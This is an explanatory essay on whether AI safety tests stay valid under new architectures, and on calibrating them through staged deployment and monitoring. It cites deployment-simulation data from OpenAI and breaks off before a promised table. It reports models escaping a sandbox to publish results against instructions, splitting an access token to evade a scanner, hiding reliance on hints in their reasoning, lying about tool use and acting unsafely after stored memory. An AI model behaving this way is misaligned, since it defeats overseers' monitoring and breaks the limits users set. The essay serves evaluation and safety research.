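# Recalibrating safety tests for a new AI architecture through staged deployment and monitoring

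## What makes a safety test valid, and why might a new architecture break it?

An AI evaluation tests an AI system before release and is meant to show how it will behave in use. In a typical safety evaluation, testers send the model a list of harmful requests, and a grader (a person or another model) decides whether each answer counts as misbehaviour. Other evaluations put the model in a simulated office or computer network and record what it does there. Companies and governments rely partly on these results in decisions about releasing a model, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review with more than 100 expert contributors.

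A system's architecture is its basic design, including its structure and how it computes and learns. Almost every leading language model uses the transformer architecture, a neural network that passes text through a stack of layers to predict what comes next, and testers have gained nearly all of their experience on this kind of system. If developers move to a different design, the old tests will still produce scores, but the scores may no longer predict what the system does in use. One proposal for checking this is to release the new system in small steps, watch what it does, and compare that with what the tests predicted.

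### From a sample of behaviour to behaviour in use

A safety test uses a model's answers to test questions as evidence about how it will behave in millions of other conversations that the testers will never see. Designers of exams for people have long faced the same problem. Their standard view, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) traces to the psychologist Samuel Messick, is that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted and used, not of the test itself. The same entrance exam can predict later grades for one group of students but not for another. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies this idea to AI as predictive criterion validity, which is the degree to which an evaluation score predicts performance in real deployment.

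Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists three requirements for the inference. One is enough observations to separate a real pattern from luck. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, contains 520 harmful requests, and a model that refuses all of them could still comply with about one such request in 174 (the upper limit at 95 percent confidence). A clean result on a small sample therefore doesn't rule out rare harms.

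The inference also depends on test inputs resembling real ones. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful prompts, with 9,089 real user queries. On two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real queries. If a model misbehaves only on a kind of input that almost never appears in the test but makes up most of real use, it will pass the test nearly every time and misbehave most of the time after release. A larger test drawn from the same source won't help much. However, Kaur's real queries came from ordinary use, and the benchmarks may be closer to what deliberate attackers send, as their designers intended.

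The last requirement is that good behaviour generalises beyond the inputs in the test. A model may refuse a dangerous request because it has learned to avoid the harm, or because it has learned to refuse requests phrased in a certain way. Either way it gets the same score, but in the second case it may comply when someone rewords the request. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get around a model's safety training.

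### Why generalisation rests on experience

Statisticians can work out how many observations a test needs without knowing much about the machine under test, provided that the trials are roughly independent. Collecting realistic inputs is laborious but familiar work. Generalisation is different, because no accepted theory predicts how a trained network will behave on inputs unlike those it has encountered. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026), "We do not have a satisfactory theory of generalization." He adds that one is unlikely to arrive soon without the help of more powerful AI, and that people cannot assume that a machine generalises from human principles as a human would.

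Testers don't have a theory to work from, so they rely on past failures. They know that the safety training of current language models tends to work less well when a user switches to a language that was rare in the training data, encodes the request, or wraps it in role-play, so they can include those variants in the test. But these weaknesses were all found in one family of systems. A different design could fail in ways nobody has thought of, and testers who had covered all the old weak points would have no particular reason to notice.

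Kaur draws an apt comparison with medicine. Drug trials often measure a stand-in, such as a laboratory value, instead of the outcome patients care about. The stand-in supports a claim about the outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population the drug is for. On this analogy, a new architecture is a new population. This is a reason to doubt that existing safety tests remain valid, but it doesn't show that they are invalid, because a new design that learns from the same text and human feedback may well fail in the same places as the old one.

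### The gap that already exists

Even for familiar systems, performance on tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evaluation gap" and trace it to three limitations.

Many benchmarks do not measure what they are named for. On a multiple-choice test, a model can reach the right answer by a shortcut. Models can also do worse under test than elsewhere, and they now more commonly distinguish tests from real use (evaluation awareness). Even a sound benchmark score may be a poor guide to how a model behaves with real users. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more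 reliable models. In another, models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across a set of more than 300,000 real medical interactions. General-purpose systems also have so many uses that no one can write a test for every way they might fail.

All of this evidence predates December 2025 and concerns models of broadly the same design, so we can't use it to estimate how much wider the gap would become under a new architecture. It does show that safety tests do not work well even on current models.

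### Reasoning that leaves no readable text

Today's strongest language models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why this text is informative. Information moves through a transformer's layers in one direction only, so to carry out a long series of steps that each depend on the one before, the model has to write text and take it back in as input. The text serves as working memory, and people can usually read it. Testers who read it can identify a model that passed because it had memorised the answer, or one that failed because of a bug in the test software.

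Some newer designs do more of this work inside the network. A looped language model passes its internal state through the same stack of layers several times for each piece of text it produces. Looping L layers T times makes the computation L × T layers deep without making the model larger. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, an open model from ByteDance, has 48 layers and four loops, for an effective depth of 192.

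Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, took a smaller model from the same family and raised its loops from four to eight. They put the answer to a problem in the prompt as the user's guess, told the model to hide its reliance on that guess, and had a second model judge whether the written reasoning revealed it. The score for readable reasoning fell from 77.9 to 41.8 percent on logic problems, from 40.8 to 23.6 percent on science and from 54.4 to 43.6 percent on engineering. It stayed fairly stable on the five other kinds of task, and looped models as a group were no harder to read than ordinary models of similar size or depth. Extra loops can therefore make reasoning less readable on some tasks, at least in small models told to hide what they relied on, but a looped design alone doesn't determine how readable a model's reasoning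 is.

Other designs carry out intermediate steps as lists of numbers instead of words. In an experiment in *Ulterior Motives* (2026), models of this type gave morally acceptable outputs more than 91 percent of the time while their hidden reasoning was misaligned. Simple classifiers could detect the misalignment from the models' internal states, but a test of outputs alone could not. Without readable reasoning, testers can no longer check why a model passed a test, so passing is weaker evidence that the model will behave well elsewhere.

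The trend is already visible in commercial systems. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of internal coding tasks. It also reported that Astra's reasoning, one of the main ways of checking such scores, had become harder to monitor. Six days later the company amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to warn that seeing no failures in its tests does not show that the model is reliable in every setting. Press reports attributed a looped design to Astra, which Wang and colleagues treat as speculation. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than that other companies might follow its precedent until nobody could read any of a model's reasoning. Architecture is not the only factor,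 since Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that training a better base model improves reasoning without visible text, as do some architectural changes.

### Learning that continues after release

The weights of current language models, the numbers set during training, mostly stay fixed once the models are in use, partly because a network that learns new tasks tends to get worse at old ones. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) considers what happens if engineers overcome that obstacle. A model that was safe at release could drift into unsafe behaviour, either because malicious users feed it bad data or because it accidentally unlearns its safety training.

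Every benchmark report and outside sign-off refers to one specific set of weights, as *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out. Once the weights change, those documents describe a different model. Updates can be frequent. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) gives the example of Cursor Tab, a coding tool that goes through a cycle of learning and release every one and a half to two hours. A day-long evaluation of such a tool would describe a version at least a dozen updates old by the time it finished.

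Under continual learning, testers therefore have to assume that good behaviour generalises across updates as well as to new inputs. They can test again after every update, but the result can depend on which test they choose. *ContinualDrive* (2026) examined software that plans a car's path and keeps learning from new driving logs. An open-loop test compares the planned path with a recorded drive, while a closed-loop test lets the software steer in simulation, where its actions affect what happens next. For one planner, the updated version ranked above the released one on the open-loop measure in half of the main runs, but below it on every closed-loop score.

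### Memory that persists between sessions

Many AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out tasks) now keep notes from one session to the next. These notes can change an agent's behaviour even when its weights stay the same. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file, for a user who told them to stop asking for confirmation, and the agents wrote notes about this preference. In fresh sessions, the researchers then gave them 300 simulated high-stakes tasks, each with a problem that a check would have revealed. Without the notes, two Claude models acted unsafely in fewer than 1 percent of runs. With the notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in 66 to 81 percent of runs, depending on the set of tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35 to 58 percent. A raw transcript of the earlier session also raised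 the rates, to between 10 and 60 percent, so careless note-taking was not the whole cause.

These tasks were designed to fall outside what the user had permitted, so the percentages don't estimate how often agents go wrong in ordinary work. They do show how far off a test in a fresh session can be. An agent responds to the request plus everything it has stored, but a fresh session tests only its initial state, which a working agent moves past on its first day. Memory therefore makes test inputs less like real ones. It also changes what counts as enough observations, because a thousand fresh sessions include no observations of an agent with three months of notes.

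Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, studied the slower version of the problem. They first had an email assistant work through a real Enron mailbox from the period before the energy company collapsed. Violations accumulated over time, but they also accumulated for an assistant without memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive. To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers froze the agent's memory at successive points and asked each frozen copy the same questions. The rate of violations due to memory still tended to rise as the memory grew, with no attacker involved.

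### The reply: measure the link again

Someone can accept all of this and still argue that developers can correct their predictions for a new architecture through staged deployment, monitoring and calibration. Staged deployment means releasing a system in steps of growing size or stakes, and deciding after each step whether to widen, hold or withdraw the release. Monitoring means recording and checking what the released system does in real use. Calibration means measuring how test results relate to observed behaviour and correcting predictions accordingly. For example, if tests predict two cases of some misbehaviour per 10,000 conversations and monitoring finds six, the developer knows that the tests underestimated the rate by a factor of three for this system, and can adjust the forecast for the next step.

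Bengio and colleagues list staged release and continuous monitoring among the ways to reduce risk, since a developer who has released a system to few people has more options if something goes wrong. The reply gives the same practices a second use, as measuring instruments. It runs as follows:

1. How closely test results track behaviour in use is an empirical quantity, which can differ between architectures and which developers can measure.
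2. A limited release yields that measurement soon enough to guide the wider release (*time*).
3. Monitoring detects the misbehaviour that occurs during the limited release (*observability*).
4. The kinds of misbehaviour that matter occur often enough to show up in a limited release (*rare events*).
5. The system behaves in wide, high-stakes use as it did in limited use (*stable behaviour*).
6. Therefore each new architecture needs a period of measurement, and not a new theory of how it generalises.

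The opening premise is hard to dispute, as long as "quantity" is not taken to mean a single number. The link will differ between kinds of misbehaviour, groups of users and sets of tools, and for some of them the test may turn out to have predicted nothing. The conclusion also has some support, because developers have no theory of generalisation for transformers either and release them anyway. Pachocki draws a similar practical lesson from this lack of theory, saying that the ability to check alignment methods by experiment is at present arguably more important than the methods themselves.

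The dispute is over the four premises in between, and the design changes above cast doubt on three of them. If a model reasons without producing text, monitors have one less place to look for misbehaviour, which weakens the premise of observability. A system that keeps learning may start to behave differently after the developer measures it, even if its users stay the same, so the premise of stable behaviour is also in doubt. If the risk grows as the system stores months of memory, a two-week release will not measure the later risk, however many people take part. The premise about rare events is doubtful under any architecture, because a limited release is a small sample.

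## How would staged deployment recalibrate the tests?

To recalibrate the tests, a developer has to write down what the tests predict before anyone uses the system, then count the same behaviours the same way at each stage. Releasing the system in stages doesn't by itself measure how accurate those predictions were.

### What the developer settles before release

The developer starts by listing the misbehaviours and defining each one precisely enough that two graders would usually agree. "Deception" is too vague to count, but a grader can count the times a model falsely tells a user that it ran a web search. The forecast and the count also need to use the same unit, or comparing them would produce a spurious error. If a model misbehaves in 2 of every 100,000 replies and each conversation has ten replies, it could misbehave in up to 20 of every 100,000 conversations.

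Next, the developer freezes the graders. If the grader is a language model, this means keeping the same model and instructions throughout. Otherwise an improved grader could find more cases after release, and the tests would look too optimistic even though only the grader had changed.

The developer predicts a rate, with a range, for each behaviour at each stage. Each stage needs its own prediction because a company's programmers use a model differently from the public. The developer also writes down which observed rates would lead it to widen, hold or withdraw the release, and the dates on which it will look at the count. A running count drifts up and down by chance, so a developer who checks it every day and widens the release on the first good day will tend to widen it too early.

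Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe a version of this procedure at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. In deployment simulation, they replay real past conversations with an unreleased model, grade the results using a fixed prompt for each behaviour, and record the resulting rates as forecasts. For one model, they then ran the same graders on real traffic from day 7 to day 21 after release. They compare the forecasts with the real traffic to check whether any misbehaviour missing from the list appeared, whether each known kind became more or less common as forecast, and how close the forecast rates were to the observed rates.

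### From replayed conversations to everyone

Replay is a good first stage because no user sees the output. It can't show how people change their requests once they learn what a new system can do, so live use has to follow, usually by the company's own staff. This internal deployment is also risky, since staff may give a model access to code and company systems. For GPT-6 Astra and similar models, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. Its employees then had access to Astra for weeks before the launch.

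OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during limited internal use, a model built to work alone for very long periods misbehaved in ways that the existing tests had not captured. In one task, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox (the software enclosure meant to contain it) and published them on GitHub instead. In another, it split an access token into two pieces so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, trained the model further and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

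The company's tests had not covered these failures, so there was no predicted rate to correct. Staged deployment improved the tests by adding the missing ones. A new architecture will probably need both new tests and corrected rates, but only correcting the rates requires a forecast.

Developers often release a model to selected partners next. In June 2026, at the US government's request, OpenAI gave its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted organisations first. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the company wanted to learn whether its safeguards would limit misuse and whether legitimate users could still get their work done. According to Fortune, the government wanted to keep advanced hacking capabilities away from bad actors and hostile states. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra went first to businesses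 so they could repair vulnerabilities. Google also withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public at first, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Starting with trusted partners is a sensible way to limit misuse, but they are a poor sample for calibration because a company's security team won't use a model as the public does. The most informative stage for calibration is release to a small random sample of ordinary users. These users differ from everyone else only by chance, so the misbehaviour rate among them is a fair estimate of the rate a wide release would produce, at least at first.

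### A worked example

Suppose the tests predict 2 cases of some misbehaviour per 100,000 conversations. The developer decides in advance to move from stage one to stage two only if the whole 95 percent interval for the rate in deployment is below 20 per 100,000, and to release the system to everyone only if the whole interval is below 10. The second limit is stricter because the same rate harms more people in a wider release. If the interval includes the limit, the developer keeps the release at its current size and continues counting until the next date set in advance. If the whole interval is above the limit, the developer withdraws the system.

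| | Conversations | Cases | Rate per 100,000 | 95% interval | Rate ÷ prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage one | 100,000 | 7 | 7.0 | 2.8 to 14.4 | 3.5 |
| Stage two | 1,000,000 | 60 | 6.0 | 4.6 to 7.7 | 3.0 |

Stage one shows that the prediction was too low. If the true rate were 2 per 100,000, a sample of this size would contain seven or more cases only about once in 220 tries. The sample is too small to show how far off the prediction was, and the tests could be out by a factor of anywhere from 1.4 to 7. But the whole interval for the rate lies below 20 per 100,000, so the developer goes on to stage two. With ten times as many conversations, the range for the factor narrows to between 2.3 and 3.9, with a best estimate of 3, and the rate is clearly below 10 per 100,000.

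Both intervals assume that cases occur independently. If one persistent user caused 30 of the 60 cases, the real uncertainty would be much larger. The factor of 3 also assumes that the prediction is exact. If the prediction came from 20 cases in a million replayed conversations, the range for the factor would widen to about 1.8 to 5.

The developer now knows the real rate for the model it has released, but it still needs the test for anything it has not yet released. Say the next version scores 4 per 100,000 on the same test. That is well under the limit of 10, but multiplying it by 3 gives a forecast of 12, so the developer has a reason to fix the new version before anyone uses it. The forecast depends on the factor staying at 3 from one version to the next.

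### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

So far the example has treated every flag as a real case and every unflagged conversation as harmless. Suppose instead that the grader catches 70 percent of real cases and wrongly flags 1 harmless conversation in 100,000. The measured rate *m* then mixes real cases with false flags:

*m* = *r* × *t* + *f* × (1 − *t*)

Here *t* is the true rate, *r* is the share of real cases that the grader catches, and *f* is the share of harmless conversations that it wrongly flags. Solving for *t* gives

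*t* = (*m* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and have long used it to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction to language models that grade other models. In stage two, the developer subtracts 1 false flag from the measured 6 and divides by 0.7, the share of cases the grader catches. This gives an estimated true rate of 7.1 per 100,000, with an interval from 5.1 to 9.6. The system still passes because the upper end is just below the limit of 10. If the grader caught 60 percent of cases instead of 70, the upper end would be 11.2 and the developer would have to hold.

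The correction changes the comparison with the tests even more. The predicted 2 came from the same grader, so it also contains about 1 false flag. That leaves 1 real flag per 100,000 in the tests and 5 in use, so the tests underestimated the rate by a factor of 5. False flags make the tests look more accurate than they are because they add the same amount to both rates. Missed cases don't affect the ratio because they shrink both rates in the same proportion. The next version's test score of 4 consists of about 3 real flags and 1 false one, so the developer should now expect 3 × 5 real flags plus 1 false one in use, or 16 per 100,000 instead of 12.

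This factor is fragile because the predicted rate is so close to the false-flag rate. With 1.5 false flags per 100,000, the factor would be 9, and with 0.5 it would be less than 4. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) deals with the same difficulty in estimating how much of what Pinterest users see breaks the site's rules. If 1 item in 1,000 breaks a rule and the grader wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the rest, about half of everything it flags is harmless. The paper's rule of thumb is to correct for false flags once their rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the example, the false-flag rate is a sixth of the measured rate in stage two and half of it in the tests.

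People have to check the grader's work to find *r* and *f*. False flags are easy to count, because reviewers can read all 60 flagged conversations and should find about 10 harmless ones. Missed cases are much harder to find. There are about 21 among the 999,940 unflagged conversations, or 1 in 47,000, so reviewers who read at random would almost never find one. Dobi and colleagues sample more heavily from items that are likely to be violations, then reweight the results to keep the estimate unbiased.

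No formula can make up for a weak grader. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examined agents that handle transactions in multi-turn conversations, the grader recognised only about a fifth of the defect patterns. A rate near zero from such a grader is almost no evidence about the true rate. The formula can also give impossible results. As *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out, the estimate is negative whenever the measured rate is below the rate of false flags. If stage one had produced no flags, the "corrected" rate would have been minus 1.4 per 100,000.

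A grader may be less accurate on a new architecture than on the old one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that a developer can reuse a grader's error rates for another model only by assuming that the grader makes the same errors on both. Williams and colleagues detected misaligned behaviour with graders that read the model's written reasoning. If a new architecture produced less written reasoning, and the grader caught 35 percent of cases instead of 70, the measured rate in stage two would fall from 6 to 3.5 per 100,000 with no change in behaviour. The developer therefore has to recheck its graders against human judgement on the new system's outputs before using them to recalibrate the tests.

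### Other behaviours and other models

This work yields a correction for only one behaviour. Tests for other behaviours use different prompts and can be wrong by different amounts or in the opposite direction. When Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts for GPT-5.4 with real use, harassment was 1.7 times as common as predicted and emotional reliance (replies that encourage a user to depend on the model) was 3 times as common, while self-harm content was a third less common than predicted.

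Many tests don't produce a rate that a developer can compare directly with real use. OpenAI also tests its models on difficult prompts, drawn from past conversations in which a model misbehaved, and reports the percentage of unsafe answers. GPT-5 gave unsafe answers to 11.7 percent of the prompts about hate, and produced 11.4 cases of hateful content per 100,000 replies in real use. It gave unsafe answers to only 5.4 percent of the prompts about sexual content, but produced 69.4 cases per 100,000 replies. A developer who used the ratio for hate to predict the rate for sexual content would have expected about 5 cases per 100,000 replies, roughly one-thirteenth of the actual rate.

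With results from several models, a developer can estimate the conversion for each behaviour separately. Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each kind of content to results from three earlier models:

log(rate in use) = α × log(test score) + β

The constant β sets the overall level, and α measures how strongly the rate in use depends on the test score. If α is 1, doubling the score doubles the rate, and if α is 0, the rate does not depend on the score. α can also be negative, as it was for violent wrongdoing, where the model with the lowest (best) test score had the highest rate in use and the model with the highest score had the lowest rate. For extremism, α could not be estimated because none of the three models gave an unsafe answer on the test, although one had about 18 times the rate of another in real use. With only three models, the order would be exactly reversed one time in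 six even if scores and rates were unrelated.

Measuring many behaviours on the same model shows the developer roughly how far a test can miss. If the tests for 20 behaviours all underestimate by a factor of 2 to 4, the errors may share a cause, such as an unrealistic test environment, and a similar error is a reasonable guess for a twenty-first behaviour that nobody has yet observed. If the errors range from overestimating by a factor of 2 to underestimating by a factor of 20, the developer has to allow for at least that much error in the twenty-first. This reasoning assumes that the unobserved behaviour is typical of the group. It is least convincing for behaviour that is very rare or that a model conceals, which is what a developer would most like to forecast.

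### Where the idea comes from

The best-known early example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI published the smallest version in February and larger ones in May, August and November because it feared that people would use the model for fake news, impersonation and spam. Meanwhile, OpenAI worked with four outside research groups and watched online forums. It found people discussing misuse but no evidence of direct misuse, and warned that highly skilled groups, such as state-sponsored ones, would be hard to observe.

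GPT-2's stages were successively larger models, not a growing number of users of one model, so each stage gave evidence about a weaker model than the one released next. OpenAI also published the weights, which no developer can take back once people have copied them. Even a developer that keeps the weights private at first can lose control of the schedule. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) cites Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights leaked 12 days after its developer first offered hosted access.

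OpenAI later turned the practice into a general principle. Its co-founder Greg Brockman recommends "early and frequent contact with reality" to avoid unnoticed prediction errors (quoted in Willison, 2023). He also suggests releasing successive snapshots from a single training run, so that each system is only slightly better than the last. OpenAI's post *How we think about safety and alignment* calls the principle iterative deployment and bases it on the view that AI improves continuously, so people can learn how to make the next system safe by using the current one. Miles Brundage, who co-wrote the GPT-2 report and later led policy research at OpenAI, objected that the post favours releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). According to the post, lessons from earlier models or different training methods are "useful but not definitive" for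 future ones, a caveat that bears directly on new architectures.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* gives monitoring a smaller role. The proposal relies mainly on audits during training, which use many methods in parallel to look for signs of misalignment, and uses monitoring after release as a backup. If either produces a warning sign, the developer looks for the cause, rewinds part of the training and tries again. The post concedes that each round selects slightly for misaligned models that can pass the checks. Calibration has the same weakness, because a developer who retrains a model until it does well on a test may improve the score more than the behaviour, and the old correction factor will then be too small.

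Zach Stein-Perlman is more sceptical. In *Staged release* (2024), which is mainly about misuse of models that companies keep on their own servers, he observed that few releases advance much beyond existing models, so there is little need to introduce them gradually. He argued that a company with good tests, a safety margin, robust safeguards and close monitoring would not need staged release, although he thought no company yet did all of this well. He expected staging to matter more once fairly small advances could enable catastrophic misuse. A commenter replied that the need for staging also depends on whether the model has unpatched flaws that somewhat broader testing would reveal.

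The case against staged deployment is weaker for a new architecture, even if the new system is no more capable than the old one. That would be a small step by Stein-Perlman's measure, but his argument for skipping the stages depends on the tests working, and tests calibrated on the old architecture may not work on the new one.

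## How well have tests predicted the behaviour of models already deployed?

The best evidence so far comes from a deployment simulation study by Williams and colleagues at OpenAI, which compares forecasts for three model releases with the models' behaviour after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two of the actual rate, and most large changes went in the direction forecast. For the newest model, though, the forecasts were on average no better than assuming it would behave like the previous one.

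### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 are with GPT-5.4, from the two weeks in which OpenAI measured it, and about 200,000 are with each of the other models. The researchers used only conversations from people who let OpenAI train on their data. They left out business accounts, other companies' software, the coding agent Codex and conversations with attached files, so the results describe ordinary chat.

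The forecasts of GPT-5.4's behaviour started from user messages picked at random from conversations with GPT-5.2. Each conversation was cut off after the chosen message, and GPT-5.4 wrote the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking then checked that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the rates it found became the forecasts. Eleven of the 20 kinds are disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the result of a web search.

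Replay covers only one reply. In preliminary experiments the researchers simulated several turns and saw no meaningful improvement in the forecasts.

The forecast error is the larger of *p*/*o* and *o*/*p*, where *p* is the forecast rate and *o* is the observed rate. If the observed rate is 20, forecasts of 10 and 40 both have an error of 2. A perfect forecast has an error of 1.

The study compares simulation with two methods that need fewer resources. One assumes each rate will stay the same as the previous model's. The other uses the difficult prompts that OpenAI already relied on for release decisions, and converts their scores into rates with the fitted line described earlier. These prompts cover only nine of the eleven kinds of disallowed content.

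### Large changes and small ones

Nine kinds of content over three releases give 27 changes in rate, 13 of them by a factor of at least 1.5. Of those 13, simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 (92 percent) and the difficult prompts did so for 7 (54 percent). Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were on extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer, so the test predicted no change each time. In the 10 cases where the test scores did change, they changed in the right direction 7 times. On the 14 smaller changes, simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, both close to guessing.

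OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and observed rates. This is limited evidence of accuracy, because some of the behaviours are more than 100 times as common as others, and any method that roughly separates common behaviours from rare ones will get a high correlation. In the published rates for GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for forecasts that reuse the previous model's rates. The median error is also similar, at 1.5 for simulation across all the releases and about 1.5 for the previous model's rates on GPT-5.4.

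The two methods differ in where they go wrong, as a few of the GPT-5.4 results show (all rates are per 100,000 replies):

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
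| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Simulation does best when a behaviour's rate changes a lot. Lying about tools became three times as common with GPT-5.4, and the forecast was almost exactly right. Simulation came closer to the actual rate than the previous rate did for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Developers can't use this pattern to choose between the two methods, because nobody knows before release which rates will change that much. The 92 percent figure has the same limitation, because it also covers only changes that turned out to be large.

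Simulation has a clearer advantage over the difficult prompts. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the fitted line forecast a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The real rate was 11.4, and simulation had forecast 12.0. Simulation's worst error was a factor of 3.5 across the nine kinds of content that both methods cover.

### The preregistered tests

The researchers registered their GPT-5.4 predictions and statistical tests publicly in advance. The tests use a different score from the ratio described above. If the grader flags *K* of *N* real replies, a forecast *p* scores

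−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

A lower score is better because it means the actual count was less surprising given the forecast. The score weights common behaviours more heavily, since they contribute more flagged replies.

For each behaviour, the researchers subtracted the baseline's score from the simulation's, then averaged the differences. If neither method were better, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. The p-value is therefore the share of all possible ways of assigning plus and minus signs to the differences that would give an average at least as favourable to simulation as the observed one.

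The researchers calculated these p-values for three versions of the forecasts:

| Version | Simulation against previous rates | Simulation against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but with outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, corrected after the team saw the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The first hypothesis, that simulation predicts better than the previous model's rates, failed. Simulation would have done better on average without one behaviour, "fabricated facts", which the grader flags when a model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise. The simulation forecast for this behaviour was far too low, while the previous model's rate was nearly right.

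The second hypothesis, that simulation beats the difficult prompts, passed narrowly, with 24 of the 512 possible sign patterns at least as favourable. But the team had made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts in April, after GPT-5.4 was already in use. They first inspected the outcomes the next day, then found and corrected two mistakes in the baselines, both of which had made simulation look better than it was. Williams and colleagues therefore say the final result should not count as confirmatory. Only the March forecasts could have informed the decision to release GPT-5.4, and they did not significantly beat either baseline.

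The last hypothesis was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies. An automated audit of the real GPT-5.4 conversations found none. This conclusion assumes that the audit detects every new behaviour that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. The evidence for that assumption is one success in hindsight, when the same kind of audit found calculator hacking in simulated GPT-5.1 conversations. OpenAI already knew about that behaviour, and it was fairly common.

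### Why the forecast for calculator hacking failed

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.4, the forecast rate was 1.7 per 100,000 and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The forecast implied a steep fall from GPT-5.2's rate, but the rate tripled. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been off by a factor of about 3.

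An error like this can arise because the replay environment differs from the real product, or because people send the new model different messages from those they sent the old one. To separate the two, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. The whole error then splits into two ratios:

observed rate / forecast = (observed rate / GPT-5.4 replayed on its own conversations) × (GPT-5.4 replayed on its own conversations / GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations)

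The first ratio compares the same model on the same conversations, so any gap beyond chance comes from the environment. In the second, only the conversations differ. The two gaps can partly cancel, for example if the environment makes a behaviour too rare while the old conversations make it too common.

The environment accounted for most of the largest errors, including calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from what ChatGPT users get, a mismatch they have since fixed. That would fit calculator hacking, since how often a model misuses a browser tool plausibly depends on how the tool is set up.

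This is fairly good news for developers, because they can improve their own software more easily than they can predict what users will type. But the evidence comes from four releases in one model family, which people used in much the same way. The study also warns against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden, large increase in what models can do.

Rates also drift while a single model is in use. For the typical behaviour, the rate varied more over the weeks of one model's deployment than from one model to the next, but the behaviours that varied most changed more between models. OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions and other settings during that time, which probably caused some of the drift. The researchers drew their prefixes from a long period and now think that the most recent conversations might have worked better. The real-use rate that a developer calibrates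 against therefore depends on when the developer measures it.

### Would the last correction have improved the next forecast?

The earlier worked example assumed that the correction factor stays the same from one version to the next. Williams and colleagues do not test this, but their published rates allow a rough check. The table gives the observed rate divided by the simulated forecast:

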